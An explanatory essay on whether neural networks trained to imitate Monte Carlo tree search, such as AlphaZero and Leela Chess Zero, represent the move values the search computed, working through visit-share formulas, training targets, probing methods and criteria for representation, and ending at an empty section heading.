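# Do networks trained to imitate tree search represent the values the search computed?

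## What does the search compute, and what is the network trained to copy?

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level. It combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes in a position and returns, in a single pass, a probability for each legal move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search explores many lines of play from the same position, uses the network to evaluate the positions they reach, and selects a move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero as a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero for chess.

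AlphaZero starts with only the rules of the game and learns by playing against itself. Its search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone, so training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selects. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. This is a form of distillation, which means training a network to reproduce the results of a process that requires more computation.

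The search bases its preferences between moves on estimates of the value, or expected game result, of the positions it visits. Almost none of these estimates go into the training data. A network might still learn to compute something like them internally, because the preferences depend on them. It might instead learn which moves a search tends to favour, without estimating what each move is worth. Deciding between these possibilities requires knowing exactly what the search computes and which part of that is used to train the network.

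### One simulation of the search

Researchers proposed Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses, in 2006 for playing Go. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, credit it with raising Go programs from average amateur strength to an advanced but not yet professional level. The standard way to judge a position was to play on from it, often at random, until the game ended. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero replaced these trial games with the network's estimate of the position.

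The search builds a tree whose root is the position on the board and whose branches are moves. For every move a from a position s, the program stores three numbers. The prior P(s,a) is the probability that the network's policy head gave the move. The visit count N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have gone through the move. The search value Q(s,a) is the average of all the evaluations below the move in the tree. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes Leela's search procedure, which closely follows AlphaZero's.

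Each simulation begins at the root with selection. At every position on its way down, the search follows the move with the highest score:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here N(s) is the total number of visits to the moves from s. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks each time the search visits the move and grows slowly as it visits others. The factor c sets the balance between the two terms. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a later study of AlphaZero in chess, gives c as log((1 + N(s) + c_base) / c_base) + c_init, where c_base and c_init are fixed settings, so exploration gains a little weight as the search goes on. A move without visits has no average yet, so Leela uses a stand-in value for it.

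Selection ends when the search reaches a position it has not evaluated before. The program adds this position to the tree (expansion) and runs the network on it once (evaluation). The policy head supplies priors for the moves available there. The value head, the network's other main output, estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Leela's value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and the search uses the win probability minus the loss probability. If the game is already over by checkmate, stalemate or a draw by rule, the program scores the position exactly and skips the network.

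In the last step, the backup, the program follows the path back to the root and averages the new estimate into the Q of every move along it. It flips the estimate's sign at each move, since a good position for White is a bad one for Black.

### A position with three moves

For example, suppose White is to move and has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that c is 1.

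Suppose nine simulations have run, four through A, four through B and one through C, with averages of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.0. The square root of nine is three, so A scores 0.1 + 0.5 · 3/5 = 0.40, B scores 0.3 + 0.3 · 3/5 = 0.48, and C scores 0.0 + 0.2 · 3/2 = 0.30. The tenth simulation therefore goes through B, continues with a reply by Black, and reaches a new position, which the value head evaluates as +0.4 for White. B now has five visits and an average of (4 · 0.3 + 0.4)/5 = 0.32. The search records the same evaluation as −0.4 for Black's reply.

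After 100 simulations the position might look like this:

| Move | Prior | Search value Q | Visits (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | about 21 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | about 73 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.0 | about 6 |

These counts follow from the selection rule. The move with the highest score gets the next visit, and each visit lowers that move's bonus, so the scores become nearly equal over time. At 21, 73 and 6 visits, all three scores are about 0.34 (ignoring the 1 in the denominator, which has little effect by then).

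B has overtaken A in visits because its evaluations were better, even though the network gave A a higher prior. A's value is only 0.1 higher than C's, but A has over three times as many visits, partly because its prior is two and a half times as large. Visit counts therefore reflect both the network's priors and the values the search found, so recovering the values from the counts also requires the priors and c.

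Świechowski and colleagues describe a general form of the search that selects the move with the highest average. In match play, Leela selects the move with the most visits. Both rules give B here.

### Four meanings of "the search's value"

People who speak of the values a search computed may have any of these in mind:

- The root value is the average over all simulations, and it rates the position as a whole. In the example it is 0.21 · 0.1 + 0.73 · 0.3 + 0.06 · 0.0, or about 0.24.
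- The search values of the root moves, Q(s,a), rate each available move separately. In the example they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.0.
- The search values at interior nodes are the same kind of average for moves deeper in the tree, such as each of Black's replies to B. Many of them rest on one or two evaluations and are correspondingly rough.
- The leaf evaluations are the value head's single-pass estimates for the positions where simulations ended. All the averages are built from these, together with the exact scores of finished games.

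The root value, 0.24, is lower than the value of the best move, B, because the search averages over all its visits, including the 27 to A and C. Lan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search*, contrast this averaging with minimax, the older approach in game programs, which assumes the best move at every turn. Minimax would give 0.3 here. As the search runs longer and its visits concentrate on B, the two values approach each other. At any finite length, though, the root value depends partly on how much the priors made the search explore.

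All four differ from the network value v(s), which is the value head's estimate for the root position before any search. The network outputs v(s) by design, so finding v(s) inside it only confirms what had to be there. The network has no output for Q(s,A), Q(s,B) or Q(s,C), so if it represents those values, it does so without having been designed to.

In a trivial sense, the network has the search's values, because its own value head produced nearly every leaf evaluation. But it produced them over many separate passes, each with a different position as input. It is unclear whether one pass, with only the root position as input, yields anything like the search's averages.

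### What the training data keep

AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move of its training games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that the program saved three items per position: the position s, the search probabilities π, and the final result z. With the usual setting, π is each root move's share of the visits, which is (0.21, 0.73, 0.06) in the example. The result z is +1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost. AlphaZero added 0 for a draw.

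Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs p (the move probabilities) and v (the value) lie from these targets:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The sum is over the legal moves. The last term, weighted by k, discourages large parameters, which helps prevent the network from fitting its training positions too closely.

The first term trains the value head. Its target is the result of the game, and every position in that game gets the same result, seen from the side to move. A single result is a very noisy measure of how good a position was, since a blunder forty moves later can reverse it. Over many games, the squared error is smallest when v equals the average result from positions like s, so the value head learns to estimate the expected result. If White plays B and wins, the position is recorded as +1, with no information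 about how A or C would have turned out.

The middle term, the cross-entropy, trains the policy head to match the visit shares. It is about 1.12 when the network outputs the example's priors, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.73 if the output matched the shares exactly. The gradient for each move's score, before the network turns scores into probabilities, is the output minus the target: 0.29 for A, −0.43 for B and 0.14 for C. Training therefore lowers the scores of A and C and raises B's. The search affects this term only through the visit shares, so two searches that ended with the same shares would train the policy head identically, even if their averages differed.

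So the loss contains no Q. The search values still influence the training data indirectly, because they affect the visit shares and, through them, the moves and results of the games. They could also end a game early in AlphaGo Zero, which resigned when the search value dropped below a threshold. Sandmann and colleagues describe the same two targets for Leela, whose policy head learns from the root visit shares and whose value head learns from the final result.

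A designer could make the value head's target less noisy by blending in the root value. The network would then train on one of the search's averages, 0.24 in the example. The training targets would still not include the separate values of A, B and C, and whether the network had formed them would remain an open question.

### The network in Leela

Most of the detailed research on such networks in chess has used one Leela model. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, report that it has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the small version of the language model GPT-2. Sandmann and colleagues put the same model at about 95 million parameters. A layer is one stage of the computation, which takes the numbers from the previous stage and computes new ones. Activations are the numbers the layers compute for a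 given input. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from the activations.

The Leela model is a transformer, like today's language models, but it works on the 64 squares of the board instead of a sequence of tokens, which are roughly words. Each square has its own list of 768 numbers, called activations, which every layer updates using information from the other squares. A layer's output for one board position is therefore 49,152 numbers. Jenner and colleagues found that information about a move is typically in the activations of the squares involved in that move, which narrows down where to look for it.

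The output heads all take the final activations, from the fifteenth layer, as input. The policy head scores each pair of starting and landing squares, then turns the scores of the legal moves into probabilities. For an ordinary move, the score depends only on the final activations at its two squares. The value head compresses the activations from all 64 squares into one list and reduces that to the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. A third head, which AlphaZero lacks, predicts how long the game will last.

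The policy and value heads share their layers, so the activations that the policy head reads also contain information that the value head needs. For AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind compared networks that combined policy and value with separate networks for each, all trained on the same set of self-play games. The combined version predicted professional players' moves slightly less well, but its value estimates were more accurate and it raised playing strength by about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning. The researchers attribute the gain partly to more efficient computation and mainly to a shared representation that serves both purposes. This gives some reason to expect the shared layers to represent the values of whole positions. It is weaker evidence that they represent the values of single moves, which neither head has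 to output.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed AlphaZero's network for human chess concepts, from whether there is a passed pawn to a full evaluation of the position. They could predict many of these concepts from the network's activations, but they warn that such results show correlation, not causation.

### How much the search adds

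If the network copied the search perfectly, the program would not need the search, but AlphaGo Zero's network fell far short of that. Silver and colleagues entered the bare network in a tournament, where it always played its most probable move and reached an Elo rating of 3,055. The full program, with five seconds of search per move, reached 5,185. Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means odds of more than 100,000 to one against the bare network. The bare network was still a strong player, rated close to AlphaGo Fan (3,144), the search-based version that had beaten the European champion two years earlier. Lan and colleagues read these figures as a hint that better training of the policy head cannot easily replace search.

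These figures are from 2017 and concern Go. Networks have since improved, and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) rates a recent Leela network of 191 million parameters at 2,374 Elo in chess without search. Its training games came from an earlier Leela network that searched 600 positions per move. The paper gives no rating for the full engine on the same scale, so its result does not update the 2,130-point gap. The 2,374 rating also can't be compared with the Go ratings, which come from a different game and a different pool of players.

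Monroe and colleagues also had the same network evaluate the position after each legal move and play the move whose resulting position its value head rated best. This raised its rating from 2,374 to 2,466 and its score on 10,000 chess puzzles from 93.5% to 97.2%, but took about twenty times the computation. When applied to positions one move ahead, the value head therefore supplies information that the policy head had not fully used in the single pass.

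Sandmann and colleagues directly compared the network with the search on a selected set of 8,648 puzzles that the older Leela model gets wrong. Run with its original training settings, the search placed an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, which had the highest Q at the root in 99.5% of the puzzles. Because they chose puzzles that the network fails, the results don't measure how often it differs from the search in ordinary play, and such positions probably never came up in training. The results still show that the network's output can differ sharply from the target that the same training procedure would have set.

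## How much do the training targets reveal about the search's values?

The policy head learns from the search only through the visit shares at the root, so those shares must contain anything it learns about the search's values. The selection rule determines how values affect visits, which gives an approximate formula relating the values to the shares. Inverting that formula shows what information about the values the shares contain.

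### From values to visit shares

Late in a search, the selection scores of the moves are nearly equal, at about 0.34 in the example with moves A, B and C. Let α be this common score, P(a) the prior of move a, and p(a) its share of the visits. Ignoring the 1 in the rule's denominator, the score of a move is Q(a) + λ · P(a)/p(a), where λ = c/√N and N is the number of simulations. Setting every score equal to α and solving for the share gives:

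p(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

The number α must be larger than every Q, and only one such number makes the shares sum to one. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) derives the formula this way and finds α by successive approximation.

In the example, c is 1 and N is 100, so λ is 0.1. The shares sum to one when α is about 0.341. A's share is then 0.1 · 0.5/(0.341 − 0.1), or about 0.21. The same calculation gives about 0.73 for B and 0.06 for C. These shares match the visit counts. As the search gets longer, λ shrinks and the priors matter less. After 10,000 simulations with the same values, λ would be 0.01 and B would have about 97% of the visits.

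The result goes back to Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*. They showed that the visit shares approximate the solution to an optimization problem, which is to choose the shares p that maximize

Σ p(a) Q(a) − λ Σ P(a) log(P(a)/p(a))

The first sum is the expected value of a move drawn at random from p. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so λ sets the penalty for moving away from the prior. Increasing a move's share p(a) changes the whole expression at the rate Q(a) + λ · P(a)/p(a), which is the move's selection score. At the maximum these rates must all be equal, because otherwise shifting share from a move with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would increase the expression. This condition gives the same formula.

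The search changes the shares only one visit at a time. Grill and colleagues proved that each visit goes to the move where an extra visit improves the expression fastest, and that this move never has more than its ideal share before the visit. The actual shares therefore follow the ideal ones, even though AlphaZero's designers chose the selection rule by hand and without this problem in mind.

Grill and colleagues also trained networks on the exact solution instead of the visit shares. They used a small version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of its environment instead of receiving the rules. On the Atari game Ms. Pacman, the exact targets clearly helped when the search ran 5 simulations per step, since five visits can only produce very coarse shares. The exact targets made no noticeable difference at 50 simulations, apparently because that is enough when there are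 at most 18 actions to choose from.

### From visit shares back to values

Solving the formula for the value gives:

Q(a) = α − λ · P(a)/p(a)

With the rounded shares of 0.21, 0.73 and 0.06, the last term is about 0.238 for A, 0.041 for B and 0.333 for C. B is therefore 0.197 better than A, and A is 0.095 better than C. The true differences are 0.2 and 0.1, so anyone who knows λ and the priors can recover the differences between the search values from the shares.

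The precision of the recovered values varies greatly between moves. A seventh visit to C would raise its recovered value by almost 0.05, while one more visit to B would raise B's by less than 0.001. In general, a small error in a move's visit share changes its recovered value by λ · P(a)/p(a)² times the error, so the values of moves with few visits are the least reliable.

Grill and colleagues give a bound on how far the actual shares can be from the ideal ones:

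largest error ≤ (number of moves − 1) / (number of moves + number of simulations)

For three moves and 100 simulations, the bound is 2/103, or about 0.02. An error of that size in either direction would put B's value between 0.299 and 0.301, but C's between about −0.17 and 0.08. A full-sized Go board has up to 362 possible moves, so with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations the bound is about 0.18. This worst-case error is larger than the entire share of most moves.

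The bound also assumes that the ideal shares stay fixed during the search. In practice the values change as the search continues, and the visit counts lag behind. Suppose that after the 100 simulations, six more go through C and all find a forced win, worth +1. C's average rises from 0.0 to 0.5, the highest of the three. By the formula C should have about 76% of the visits, but it has only 12 of 106. Using the formula to infer values from the actual counts would put C 0.13 below B, although C's average is now 0.2 above B's. Grill and colleagues list this delay among their reasons for preferring the exact solution as a training target.

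A move without any visits has no search value to recover. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves worth 0, 0 and 1 and priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A search that can evaluate only two moves, and picks the two with the highest priors, never evaluates the winning move. That move's visit share is zero, the same as if the search had found it hopeless.

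### The missing prior

The calculation requires the prior that guided the search, but the trained network does not output it. Its policy head has learned to output the visit shares, which differ from the prior wherever the search changed the network's move probabilities. During training, AlphaZero also adds random noise to the priors at the root so that the search tries different moves. The prior in the formula is therefore an older network's output plus noise that nobody can reconstruct from the trained network.

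Visit shares alone may not rank the moves correctly by value, because they also depend on the prior. For example, if two moves have priors of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 0.10 and 0.15, and λ is 0.1, the first move receives about 83% of the visits, and so the higher target probability, despite its lower value. A longer search would eventually favour the second move.

Repeated training makes the problem worse. The table shows what happens if the values of A, B and C stay at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.0, and each round's visit shares become the priors for the next round:

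| Round | Priors of A, B, C | Visit shares of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.21, 0.73, 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.21, 0.73, 0.06 | 0.07, 0.91, 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.07, 0.91, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.97, 0.004 |

The same values produce three different targets. By the third round, C's share is less than half a visit in 100, so a real search would probably not visit C at all. Someone who saw only the last row and assumed equal priors would conclude that C's value is more than 8 points below B's, which is impossible because values range from −1 to +1 and can differ by at most 2.

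If training continues until the search no longer changes the network's move probabilities, the target equals the prior. P(a)/p(a) is then 1 for every move with positive probability, so the formula gives them all the same value, α − λ. This can happen if several moves are equally good or if one move has all the probability. For a move with no probability, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the move's value could be anything below α. The network's output therefore reveals less about the moves it gives little or no probability as the network gets closer to reproducing its own search.

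The calculation depends on the selection rule too. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describes how different rules correspond to different penalties for leaving the prior. Under one rule closer to the original Monte Carlo tree search, the move's value is α − λ · √(P(a)/p(a)), with a different λ. Weichart's own rules give a larger bonus to moves whose evaluations vary widely. Under those rules, a move can receive visits because it is good or because its value is uncertain, and distinguishing the two also requires knowing the spread of its evaluations.

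Some programs also adjust the shares to make their play more or less random. In the forum thread *Announcing AlphaZero.jl*, a developer reports, after talking with members of the Leela community, that this adjustment should apply to the moves the program plays, not the training target. A network trained on adjusted shares would need a further correction.

### The missing level

If every Q in the example were 0.4 higher, A, B and C would be worth 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, and White would be close to winning instead of slightly better. The common score α would also rise by 0.4, to 0.741, so every difference α − Q(a) would stay the same and the visit shares would still be 0.21, 0.73 and 0.06. The policy target therefore contains information about how the moves compare, but none about how good the position is.

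The exception is a search that gives untried moves a fixed stand-in value, which does not rise with the others. Frankston and Howard start every move at 0. If each visit to a move returned the same value as before, C would get its first visit on the 7th simulation in the original example, but only on the 18th if all three moves were worth 0.4 more. The search would try fewer moves in good positions than in bad ones, so the shares would contain a little information about the overall level of the values.

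The strength of the trace depends on the program. In Danihelka and colleagues' account of AlphaZero, values run from 0 to 1 and an untried move counts as 0, the worst possible value. *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2019) instead gives an untried move the current estimate for the position it starts from. That estimate rises and falls with the values of the moves, so the trace disappears.

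MuZero's search also removes the scale of the values. Before applying the selection rule, it rescales all the values in the tree so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A position where the moves' values differ slightly can then produce the same shares as one where they differ a lot, if the range of values in its tree is proportionally smaller.

### Values deeper in the tree

The target covers only the moves at the root. B's value of 0.3 is an average over 73 simulations, and many combinations of results could have produced it. Black might have two main replies, one with 60 visits and a value of 0.25 for White, the other with 13 visits and a value of 0.53. Or every reply might be worth 0.3. B's average and visit share are the same in both cases.

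The network may still learn something about these positions. If White plays B and Black answers it, the resulting position becomes the root of a new search and adds its own training example. But the network receives that position as a separate input. The target for the original position rewards the network for working out the value of Black's replies in advance only if doing so helps it predict the share of B.

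The rough values deep in the tree are also a poor standard to measure a network against.

### Targets made from the values themselves

Other training methods use the search values more directly. Danihelka and colleagues developed Gumbel AlphaZero, which is named after a random distribution it uses to choose which moves to search. Its target is a softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. In the simplest form, which Grill and colleagues also discuss, the target is proportional to P(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). Taking logarithms gives:

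log p(a) = log P(a) + Q(a)/λ + constant

For the example, this produces shares of about 0.18, 0.79 and 0.03, which are similar to the visit shares, but the values accumulate differently. If the network reproduces each target exactly and the result becomes the next prior, every round adds Q(a)/λ to the move's log probability. With λ at 0.1, B's advantage of 0.2 over A adds 2 to the difference between their log probabilities each round. After many rounds, these differences consist of the first network's preferences plus a running total of value differences. The policy output of a network trained this way would, by design, contain something closely related to the search values.

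Gumbel AlphaZero replaces 1/λ with a multiplier that grows with the number of visits to the most visited move. It also uses an estimate of the position's value as the value of each unvisited move, so that a move's target probability isn't raised or lowered just because the search didn't visit it. This matters most when searches are short. On a small Go board, Danihelka and colleagues found that MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two.

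The softmax target still doesn't show how high or low the values are overall, since, as Danihelka and colleagues note, adding a constant to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. The target also becomes hard to interpret over time, because the running total combines values from many searches, each with its own network and multiplier.

Soemers and colleagues put the search values into the training data. Their program saves Q for every move and adjusts the policy to increase the expected value Σ p(a) Q(a). With the example's priors, the expected value is 0.14. Each move's score changes in proportion to the product p(a) (Q(a) − 0.14), which is −0.020 for A, +0.048 for B and −0.028 for C.

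Even here, the policy learns nothing about the overall level of the values. Adding 0.4 to every value also raises the average by 0.4, so the adjustments stay the same. The finished policy doesn't preserve the differences between values either, because always playing B gives the highest expected value whether B is better than A by 0.2 or by 0.01. Visit shares are graded, so they retain more about the other moves, although they don't include the values themselves.

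Experiments by Soemers and colleagues fit this account. Across a range of board games, policies trained on the values put more of their probability on one or a few moves than policies trained on visit shares. They were also at least as strong when playing without search, and in some games much stronger. These policies were weighted sums of board features with no inner layers, so the experiments show what reaches the output but not what a deep network might represent internally.

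### Averages over many searches

Two searches of the same position would give somewhat different values. The noise at the root changes which moves the search explores. Programs that keep part of the tree from the previous turn start with visit counts that depend on how the game went. The network used in the search also changes during training. Grill and colleagues drew their training data from the last 500,000 steps of play and updated the network that generated the play about every four minutes, so a single batch could contain search results from many versions of the network.

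The network receives only the position as input, with no information about which search produced the target. If the same position appears with different targets, their gradients cancel only when the network outputs the average of those targets. Most positions in chess or Go never appear twice, so in practice the network also averages over similar positions.

Values recovered from averaged visit shares can differ from the average values. Suppose a second search of the example position gives A a value of 0.3 and B a value of 0.1, the reverse of the first search. Over the two searches, A and B both average 0.2 and C averages 0. The average visit shares are about 0.52, 0.42 and 0.06 for A, B and C. Running the formula backwards on these shares puts B 0.03 above A instead of level with it, and C about 0.25 below A instead of 0.2.

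Random variation between searches therefore limits how accurately any probe could predict the values of a single search. Training can at most teach the network how searches of such positions tend to turn out. A probe should thus predict the average of several searches better than it predicts any one of them, and this gap is not evidence that the network represents the values badly.

### What the outputs could give a probe

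The value head can supply much of the missing level. Multiplying Q(a) = α − λ · P(a)/p(a) by p(a) and adding up all the moves shows that the root value is α − λ. In the example this is 0.341 − 0.1, or about 0.24, as before. Writing V for the root value, the formula becomes:

Q(a) = V + λ · (1 − P(a)/p(a))

A move's value is above the search's average value, V, when the search gave the move a larger share of visits than its prior, and below V when it gave the move a smaller share. The network value v(s) is a reasonable substitute for V, though it estimates the result of the game rather than the average of a search. With v(s), the policy output, the old prior and λ, one could estimate the search value of every move that received a fair number of visits.

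A probe can get the approximate value of the position from the two outputs alone. It can probably also get a rough ranking of the main moves, because a better move receives more visits than a worse one with the same prior. This information may be enough for a fairly high correlation with the search values, especially across positions that range from lost to won, where v(s) accounts for most of the variation. Such a correlation would not show that the network represents a value for each move.

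The exact differences in value between the main moves are harder to recover because they depend on the old prior. The outputs contain very little information about the values of moves the search hardly visited, and they do not determine the values of the opponent's individual replies. If a probe could predict these values from the activations for the root position alone, the network would be computing something that its training targets for that position do not contain.

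## What separates representing a value from reproducing the move choice it led to?

A network could match the search's move preferences perfectly without computing what any move is worth, and it could also compute the values accurately and still choose badly. Saying that a network "represents" a search value can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

### Five claims of rising strength

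The weakest claim, that someone could work out the search value from the network's activations, is trivially true. A search with fixed settings is a function of the position, so any activations that preserve the position also determine the value. A large enough probe could reconstruct the board from Leela's activations and run its own search. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the same point about language models, whose activations contain as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does.

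Finding the value in a network's activations is stronger evidence that the network represents it if the value is easy to decode. The usual test is whether a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the activations, can predict the value for positions it was not trained on. Such a probe can't run a search, but it can count material, which predicts a good part of a position's value. The probe therefore has to predict the value better from the activations than from the raw board.

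The network's outputs also allow a rough estimate of the values, so a stronger claim is that the activations contain more information about the values than the outputs do. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a way to measure this. It compares a probe that receives only a baseline, here the move probabilities and v(s), with one that also receives the activations. The difference in accuracy measures how much the activations add.

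None of this shows that the network uses the value. To show that, experiments must edit the activations to change the represented value, and the move probabilities must then change in the direction the new value implies and by roughly the right amount.

The strongest claim is that the network computes a position's value from the values of later positions, as a search does. Suppose White's move B is worth 0.3 because Black has two replies, one with 60 visits and a value of 0.25 for White, the other with 13 visits and a value of 0.53. If the network weights each reply by its visits, as the search does, raising the first reply's value by 0.1 should raise B's by about 0.08, and raising the second's by the same amount should raise B's by about 0.02, assuming the visits stay the same. If it computes a minimax value instead, B is worth 0.25, and raising the first reply's value by 0.1 raises B's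 by 0.1, while raising the second's has no effect.

Consistency among a network's value estimates is not enough to show that it represents the values the search computed. Sandmann and colleagues compared Leela's estimate for a position with the average of its estimates for the next positions, weighted by the probabilities of the moves leading to them. They note that the two should be equal in theory for a value function, but that the loss does not explicitly impose this. Any sufficiently accurate set of estimates would satisfy the equality, even if the network had learned them separately for each kind of position.

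### Does choosing well require inner values?

A strong policy arguably must compute values somewhere. Chess positions rarely repeat, so a network can't memorize the right choices. Moves are also good for different reasons, and choosing between one that wins a pawn, one that starts an attack and one that stops a threat requires a common scale. The expected game result is an obvious candidate, since the search used it to produce the training targets. In a LessWrong post about agents that play the video game Pong, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues start from a cautious version of this argument, that a policy network probably needs some internal representation of value to output an action.

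But the common scale need not be a scale of value. The policy head already computes one score per move, and training only requires these scores to reproduce the search's visit shares. A network could learn many rules that each add to or subtract from a move's score, such as a bonus for capturing an undefended piece and a penalty for leaving the queen under attack. The policies that Soemers and colleagues trained worked this way, as weighted sums of board features. Such scores rank moves by preference, but equal scores do not imply equal values, because visit shares also depend on the old prior.

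Decision theory supports the reply. Its representation theorems derive beliefs and desires from preferences alone, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. If an agent's preferences are consistent enough, an observer can assign it a scale of values, whatever goes on inside it. A description of a chess network as choosing the move with the highest value may therefore predict its play well without describing its activations.

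Herrmann and Levinstein also warn against inferring how a system works from what its training rewards. For example, a language model trained only to predict text might still track what is true, because this helps it predict. Similarly, AlphaZero's network might use Q even though its loss does not include Q.

Neither argument settles the matter, since both rest on a guess about which solution training finds more easily, but they lead to different predictions. If the network uses a scale of value, a probe trained only on positions where the best move wins material should also work where the best move promotes a pawn or attacks the king. If it uses separate rules, the probe should fail on the new positions. A network could also do both, with rules for routine positions and values for a few sharp ones, and the probe's success would then vary with the kind of position.

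The Pong experiments are weak evidence that policy networks represent values. Dumas and colleagues trained agents with separate policy and value networks, and found the value in the policy network using probes trained on the value network's output. They also tried an unsupervised method that looks for a quantity that changes sign when the two players swap perspectives, as a value should. In the policy network, this method found which side the ball was on or approaching, which also changes sign. They did not measure their probes' accuracy, and the agents' value estimates stayed close to even until the ball had passed a player.

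### Information, use and misrepresentation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three conditions for saying that activations represent a property of the input. The activations must contain information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding takes these conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and turns each into an experiment. The conditions apply to search values as well as to grammar.

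If a probe can decode a property on new positions, the activations carry information about that property. To show that the network uses this information, researchers need an edit that makes the property harder to decode and leaves the other information in the activations unchanged. Harding asks that the edit work against every plausible probe, not just the one a researcher trained, because nobody knows how the later layers read the activations. The edit should then make the output worse in an expected way. If a language model uses the information that a noun is singular, removing it should make the model unsure between "is" and "are". A switch from "is" to "was" would not be evidence that the model uses it.

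The visit-share formula predicts how the move probabilities should change if an edit alters search values. If the edit makes A, B and C look equally good, the formula returns the prior, so the probabilities should shift from 0.21, 0.73 and 0.06 towards 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, provided that the network also represents something like the old prior. An edit that made all moves equally likely, or raised the probability of an obvious blunder, would suggest general damage to the network.

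Knowing whether a network misrepresents values helps explain its mistakes. Suppose the network prefers move A although move B is better. If it represents A's value as too high, correcting that value should improve the choice. If it already represents both values correctly, the mistake must arise in how later layers use them.

Poor play is therefore compatible with accurate values. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes this point with a map. Someone who always lines up the map's compass the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map. Yetman's conditions for representation, which resemble Harding's first two, are that the information is present and exploitable, that exploiting it enables robust behaviour, and that the internal state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman considers them jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary.

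Experiments have found that a model can contain information about the best move without reliably using it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three language models navigating small grids with obstacles. In 34% to 58% of all decisions tested, depending on the model, a linear probe identified the best step while the model chose a worse one. The model chose correctly while the probe was wrong in less than 2% of decisions. This comparison favours the probe, though, because the researchers trained it on the right answers but did not train the models on the task.

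*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in Maia-2, a chess network that imitates human players of a chosen strength. The researchers selected positions where the network blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate at every setting. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. The final layer evidently received the information needed for the better move, but before retraining it did not use that information to choose the move. These concepts are facts about the board, however, so the result does not show that Maia-2 represents the values of moves.

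### Network value, search value and true result

An inner value can only be wrong relative to some standard. That standard could be the network value v(s), the search value, or the true result, meaning the outcome if both sides played perfectly (in chess, a win, a draw or a loss).

These usually favour the same side. If they agree in 95 of 100 positions, activations that track any one of them will also seem to track the other two. Only the remaining positions can tell them apart. The numbers in this table are invented, but each row describes a familiar kind of disagreement:

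| Position | Network value | Search value | True result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search finds a winning combination that the network misses | −0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| The weaker side has an unbreakable defence that neither recognizes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A short search overlooks a defence, but the network's estimate is right | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A probe reading near 0.9 in the winning combination would rule out the network value, but the network might be tracking either the search value or the true result. The unbreakable defence and the overlooked defence can separate those two. Researchers can look up the true result in endgame tablebases, which cover all chess positions with up to seven pieces. For other positions they can run a much longer search, although this gives only another search value.

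Without such positions, the question may have no answer. Harding notes that if two properties are so closely correlated in the training data that no edit can change one without the other, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

For the position as a whole, there is reason to expect the shared layers to represent the network's own value estimate. The value head learns from game results and uses the same layers as the policy head, so if those layers contained a more accurate estimate in an easily readable form, training would tend to make the value head use it. This reasoning doesn't apply to single moves, because no head outputs their values. The most informative comparisons are therefore among three quantities: Q(s,a), the true result after the move, and the value head's estimate when the network receives the resulting position as a separate input.

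### A prediction from the three-move example

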